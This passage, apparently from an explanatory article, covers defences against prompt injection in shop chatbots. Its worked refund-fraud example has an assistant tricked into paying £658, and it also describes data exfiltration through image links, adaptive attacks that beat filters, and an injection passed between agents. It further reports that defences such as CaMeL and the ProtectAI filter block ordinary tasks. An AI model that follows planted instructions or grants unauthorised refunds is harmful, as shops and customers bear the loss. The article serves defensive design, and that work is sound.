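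| Authorisation in ordinary code | Refuses whatever the customer has no right to | Yes, unless the code has a bug |
| Credentials limited to the signed-in customer | Keeps other customers' records out of reach | Yes, unless the expert can sign in as someone else |
| Confirmation through a separate channel | Stops the action until somebody approves it | Yes, if that person checks properly |
| Tags that mark customers' text as data | None | No |
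| Keeping customers' text away from any model with tools | Stops planted text from triggering a tool call | Yes, but the text can still distort answers |
| Logging | Prevents nothing, but helps the shop notice and repair the harm | No, but it makes long attacks riskier |

The measures that have no effect once the model has been persuaded are mainly useful against low-skill attackers, who tend to give up or run out of copied prompts. The other measures work equally well against skilled and low-skill attackers, because they don't depend on how well the attacker words a prompt.

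A limit on messages reduces the number of attempts, but one success can still be expensive. A limit of, say, £200 a day on automatic refunds across the whole shop caps the loss even if every refund is fraudulent. But if a fraudster uses up the £200 early in the day, honest customers have to wait for a member of staff.

Asking someone to confirm an action works only if the request goes to whoever would bear the loss. If planted text gets the assistant to change a customer's delivery address, a message to the customer's phone will probably stop it. But a fraudster would confirm their own refund, so a member of staff has to approve refunds. The message should also come from ordinary software and state the actual action, since a manipulated model could describe it falsely. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) warns that tired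 or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so a shop should ask for approval rarely.

A developer can isolate customer-written content, such as reviews, by tagging it or by keeping it out of the model's context. Tags make the model less likely to follow instructions in a review, but some risk remains because the review is still in the context. Keeping the review out removes that risk, but the model then can't use any helpful information in it. Kaya and colleagues built a prototype that isolates customer-written content on web pages, which would at least let a plugin treat reviews differently from the shop's own descriptions.

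### Two designs for the refund tool

In the kitchenware shop's original design, the model decides who is eligible for a refund, and the refund software pays whatever the assistant requests.

In a safer design, the model can only ask for a refund on a particular order. Ordinary code does the rest:

```
refund(order_number):
    customer = account signed in to this session
    order    = look up order_number
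    refuse if order does not belong to customer
    refuse if order arrived more than 30 days ago
    refuse if order has already been refunded
    amount   = price paid, from the order record
    ask staff if customer's refunds this year + amount > £50
    pay amount to the card used for the order
```

The model supplies only the order number. The customer's identity comes from the login, the amount from the order record and the destination from the original payment, so an attacker who manipulates the model cannot change any of them. If the model also filled in the customer's name, the ownership check would be useless, because the attacker could get the model to enter the name of the order's real owner.

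Suppose a fraudster has signed in to the account that placed order 4471, for a £38 kettle that arrived six days ago in perfect condition. They trick the assistant into applying a false policy that the shop now refunds any order on request. They ask for a refund on order 4472, a £240 set of pans that someone else bought, and then make two requests about the kettle. The model approves all three requests.

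| Request that the model passes on | The model decides | Code checks |
|---|---|---|
| £240 for order 4472 | The shop pays £240 | Refused, because the order belongs to another account |
| £380 for order 4471 | The shop pays £380 | The shop pays £38, the price on record |
| Another £38 for order 4471 | The shop pays £38 | Refused, because the shop has already refunded the order |
| Total loss | £658 | £38 |

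The shop still loses £38 because code cannot check whether a kettle is cracked. It could ask for a photograph, but if a model judges the photograph, the fraudster can try to fool that model too. It could also wait until the kettle arrives back at the warehouse, which is reliable but slow and expensive for a £38 item. Many shops would probably accept the loss, but they need to know how large it can get and which account caused it.

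The original design makes the assistant a confused deputy. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that security teams verify who an agent is acting for, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorised to take.

The order-lookup tool should also follow least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. Because the tool only looks up orders, its login should let it read them but not change them. The same principle applies to chatbots that can change orders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture retailer whose chatbot files returns and cancels orders, and where a customer might get it to return somebody else's sofa. They suggest asking for the customer's credentials when the model tries to act, or making other customers' data inaccessible for the whole session.

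None of this helps if the login is weak. De Ceukelaire gained access to some support agents by altering the sender's details in an email, and an ownership check would have treated him as the rightful owner. Code can also contain mistakes, as Meta's did, but developers can test a rule about order ownership far more thoroughly than they can test a model's response to every possible story.

### What a filter catches

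Buying a filter is easier than redesigning a refund tool. Suppose a large retailer's assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, including 1,000 attacks. Its filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

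Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are real. If the retailer blocks every flagged message, it blocks more than ten legitimate messages for each attack it stops. If staff read the flagged messages at one a minute, they need about 182 hours. The share of alarms that are real falls when attacks are rarer. With 100 attacks in the million messages, the filter would raise 10,094 alarms, of which 95 would be real.

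Fifty attacks still get through. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) calls stopping 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security. He is right about an assistant that could hand over the whole customer database, since one successful attack could expose all of it. But if each success costs the retailer at most £38, a filter that stops 95% of attempts may save it a lot of money. Whether a filter is good enough therefore also depends on the code around the refund tool.

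The 95% is also unlikely to last once attackers adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that rewrites planted text over six rounds and learns only whether each version worked. The filter PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set against an assistant running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. For another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6% of the adapted attacks succeeded against PIGuard.

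These filters did worst when the user's request let outside text determine the action, for example by asking the assistant to do everything on a to-do list. On GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, 54.2% of adapted attacks on such requests succeeded, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the action and its details. Ma and colleagues explain that an injection can then look like ordinary data, because the assistant is supposed to find its task in that text. A shop could reduce this risk by never letting its assistant carry out instructions found in uploaded documents.

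Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a topic filter can miss an unrelated request if it judges each message as a whole. When a visitor puts a question about furniture and an unrelated request in the same message, the filter may pass both because the question is relevant.

### The NCSC's measures

David C groups the NCSC's recommendations into four areas:

- **Awareness.** Developers should learn about prompt injection, and the people responsible for a product's risks should accept that no product or appliance removes this one.
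- **Secure design.** Safeguards that don't use a language model should restrict what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model.
- **Making attacks harder.** Developers can mark outside text as data, for example with XML tags. He advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can reword a phrase endlessly, and against trusting any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.
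- **Monitoring.** Companies should log enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls.

He recommends watching especially for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the early failures may reveal them. This advice suits the safer refund tool. An honest customer might mistype an order number once, but someone who asks for refunds on orders 4472, 4473 and 4474 is almost certainly acting dishonestly. Each refusal is much better evidence of an attack than a filter's alarm. However, full logs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, which the shop then has to protect.

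David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A reviewer has no right to issue refunds, so the refund tool should be unavailable while the model is reading reviews. The rule is easy to remember but quite strict, because a customer who asks about loose lids and then wants a refund would need a fresh context for the refund, without the reviews in it.

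### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An assistant with all three can follow a planted instruction to collect private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

External communication includes more than email. A model can put private data into the address of an image, and the customer's browser will send it to the attacker's server when it loads the image. A link can do the same if the customer clicks it. If the shop's assistant can read reviews, see the signed-in customer's order and display outside images, it may therefore have the whole trifecta even without a tool for sending messages. According to Willison, companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the way data gets out. The shop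 could let the chat window display only the shop's own images and links.

However, that fix doesn't help when the thief is the person in the chat, because the thief receives the data in the assistant's ordinary reply. In that case, the only component of the trifecta the shop can remove is access to other people's data. The trifecta also doesn't cover undeserved refunds, which don't involve data theft.

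Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can detect injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act on its own. It needs a person to approve its actions or "another reliable means of validation". The framework allows an agent to switch from one permitted pair to another within a session, as long as switching does not let an attack use all three properties.

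A public assistant always has property A, since anyone can type into the chat. It can therefore have access to private data or the power to act, but not both without supervision. Meta's example is a public travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's private details. The assistant satisfies the rule by having the user confirm every booking or payment and by opening only web addresses from trusted sources. These measures protect the traveller from a malicious hotel page, but they wouldn't stop a dishonest traveller from attacking the travel company.

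The kitchenware shop's refund assistant has all three properties. Its code checks could reasonably count as reliable validation, so staff wouldn't have to approve every £38 refund. The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but it is only a rough guide. An assistant that has no access to private data but can email its answers to any address has only properties A and C, so it satisfies the rule. A fraudster could still use it to send strangers false messages from the shop. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't deal with spam, mistakes by the agent or misinformation in its answers, and says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

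### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They don't think a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so they describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
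| Action-selector | Any action outside a fixed list, and any feedback from an action to the model | Text in the results cannot influence the model | Requests that the developer did not foresee fail |
| Plan-then-execute | New tool calls after the model has read outside text | Planted text cannot add an action, but can change the content of one | The agent cannot change its plan when it learns something new |
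| Map-reduce | Free-form answers from the models that read the documents | A malicious document affects only the result for that document | The task has to split into separate, simple questions |
| Dual LLM | Outside text in front of the model that has tools | Planted text cannot call a tool, but can corrupt a value that a tool uses | The system is harder to build, and some tasks don't divide this way |
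| Code-then-execute | Any step outside a program written in advance | Much the same as a fixed plan, for more complicated tasks | The program has to anticipate every case |
| Context-minimisation | The customer's message in the context when the model writes its answer | The customer's wording cannot steer the final answer | The answer may miss details that the customer mentioned |

Most of these patterns protect an honest user from other people's text. If the customer is the attacker, a fixed plan helps little, because the customer's message determines the plan. For the furniture retailer, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. They illustrate context-minimisation with a customer who tries to talk a chatbot into a large discount on a car. The model first turns the message into a database search for current offers. Software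 then deletes the message, including the request for a discount, and the model writes its reply from the search results alone.

Their retailer is an easier case than the kitchenware shop, because they assume that its chatbot doesn't read product reviews. The kitchenware shop could handle reviews with the map-reduce pattern. A model without tools would read each review separately and report only whether it mentions a loose lid, and ordinary code would count the answers. A shopper would learn that four of 30 reviewers had the problem, and an instruction in one review to mention a cat called Biscuit could at most change that review's answer from no to yes. But the shopper would lose the useful remark that the lid fits if you turn it the other way.

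### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute system. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the system fixes a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, which he had proposed two years earlier.

Suppose a customer uploads an invoice and asks the shop's assistant to send a receipt to the email address on it. A planning model reads the request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program:

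```
invoice = read_upload()
address = quarantined_model("Find the email address", invoice)
receipt = get_receipt(order=4471)
send_email(to=address, body=receipt)
```

A second, quarantined model with no tools reads the invoice. In the dual LLM pattern, hidden text in the invoice could still make this model return the attacker's address, and the receipt would go there. CaMeL runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a policy written in advance, such as one that allows receipts to go only to an address on the customer's account. The address came from an untrusted file, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the customer to approve it.

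CaMeL doesn't let outside text add steps to the program, and its policies restrict where data can go. Someone has to write and update those policies, and the system may ask users for approval so often that they agree to everything. Willison still called it the first credible mitigation he had seen that didn't simply add more AI.

CaMeL's guarantee is limited for a shop because CaMeL trusts the request that it turns into a program, and that request may come from a fraudster. A policy on the refund tool could still block the payment, but it would serve the same purpose as the shop's code checks. Outside text can also influence which of the planned branches the program takes. If the program pays when an uploaded report describes damage and refuses otherwise, a false report leads to payment without adding a step to the program.

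### CaMeL's measured cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results favourably, saying that it eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. In later tests, Ma and colleagues rated CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but on four of their five models it also reduced ordinary task completion more than any other defence did.

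The worst result comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which has 60 tasks that require the agent to change its plan as it goes, for instance when a checkout page tells it to log in first. Without a defence, an agent running GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed none of the tasks. The same happened with the other three models in the main comparison.

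This difference depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues count only six tasks among AgentDojo's 97 that require the agent to change its plan, whereas all of theirs do. A system that fixes its program in advance will therefore do well on AgentDojo and badly on their tasks.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent passes work to specialised ones. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing the data. In a separate test based on AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

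The models behind that average differed widely. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 but only 1.5% on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. A company using Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 would therefore have gained very little measured security from CaMeL on this test. It would still gain protection against attacks that the test didn't include, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero for GPT-5.5 doesn't show immunity to stronger, adaptive attacks.

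They also found that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't carry over from one agent to the next. In their demonstration, three agents were all running CaMeL. One read job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. The main agent put a summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the details to an outsider. A shop could have the same problem if its chat assistant described a case in plain language to a separate refund agent. The researchers solve this by sending outside text through a separate channel that the next agent's planning model cannot read. This stopped every attack in their test and lowered the score on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

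### Whether strict controls leave a useful product

AgentDyn's results support the serious objection that a company might as well use a web form if its assistant can do only what somebody planned in advance. Defences other than CaMeL also limit what an assistant can do. In the same tests, agents using the ProtectAI filter completed under 2% of tasks even without an attack, because the filter treated helpful instructions as malicious. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of 41 published defences need extra computing, and that most cannot support tasks that depend on what the agent reads along the way.

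But a shop's support desk mostly handles simpler tasks. The shopping tasks in AgentDyn take more than nine steps on average and involve 39 tools, including email, banking and a calendar. A refund takes two or three steps that the developer knows beforehand. The shop's code checks block only what its returns policy already forbids, so most honest customers would never notice them. The model still has to understand a rambling complaint, find the right order and explain why a refund isn't possible.

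The code would refuse some honest customers. Someone who received the kettle as a present doesn't own the order, and a customer whose parcel sat with a neighbour for a week might have a fair claim on day 31. The assistant would have to pass these people to a human agent, who could make an exception. If that happens in most conversations, the shop has gained little from the assistant and should reconsider its rules or its choice of product.

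A shop can also combine an imperfect model with firm limits. AgentDyn tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. The model completed 55% of the tasks, and 9.0% of the attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues consider this a more practical balance than the stricter systems offered. That attack success rate would be alarming for a tool that can pay any amount to anyone, but tolerable for one that can pay at most £38 to the card that bought the kettle. Code checks can therefore give a shop more freedom in choosing its model.

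### Answers that no check covers

Code can check a refund because it passes through a tool. An answer about the returns policy goes straight to the customer, and if it is wrong, the shop may be liable, as Air Canada was. Planted text or an ordinary mistake by the model can produce a wrong answer without triggering any action.

For a few important subjects, the shop can write the answers itself instead of leaving them to the model. When a customer asks about returns, the model can select the topic and software can display the shop's own text. Nothing written in the chat or in a review can change the 30-day return period in that text. This applies the action-selector pattern to answers. It would have given Moffatt the airline's real policy, provided that the chatbot recognised what he was asking about.

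The shop can't do this for every question without giving up the conversation that made the assistant attractive. If someone asks whether a kettle works on an induction hob, the model may have to combine a product page with a manual, and no short rule can confirm that the answer is right. The shop can show the source next to the answer, so the customer can at least see whether a claim came from the manufacturer or another customer. For questions where a wrong answer could injure someone, such as whether a damaged kettle is safe to use, it is better to show fixed advice or pass the customer to a person.
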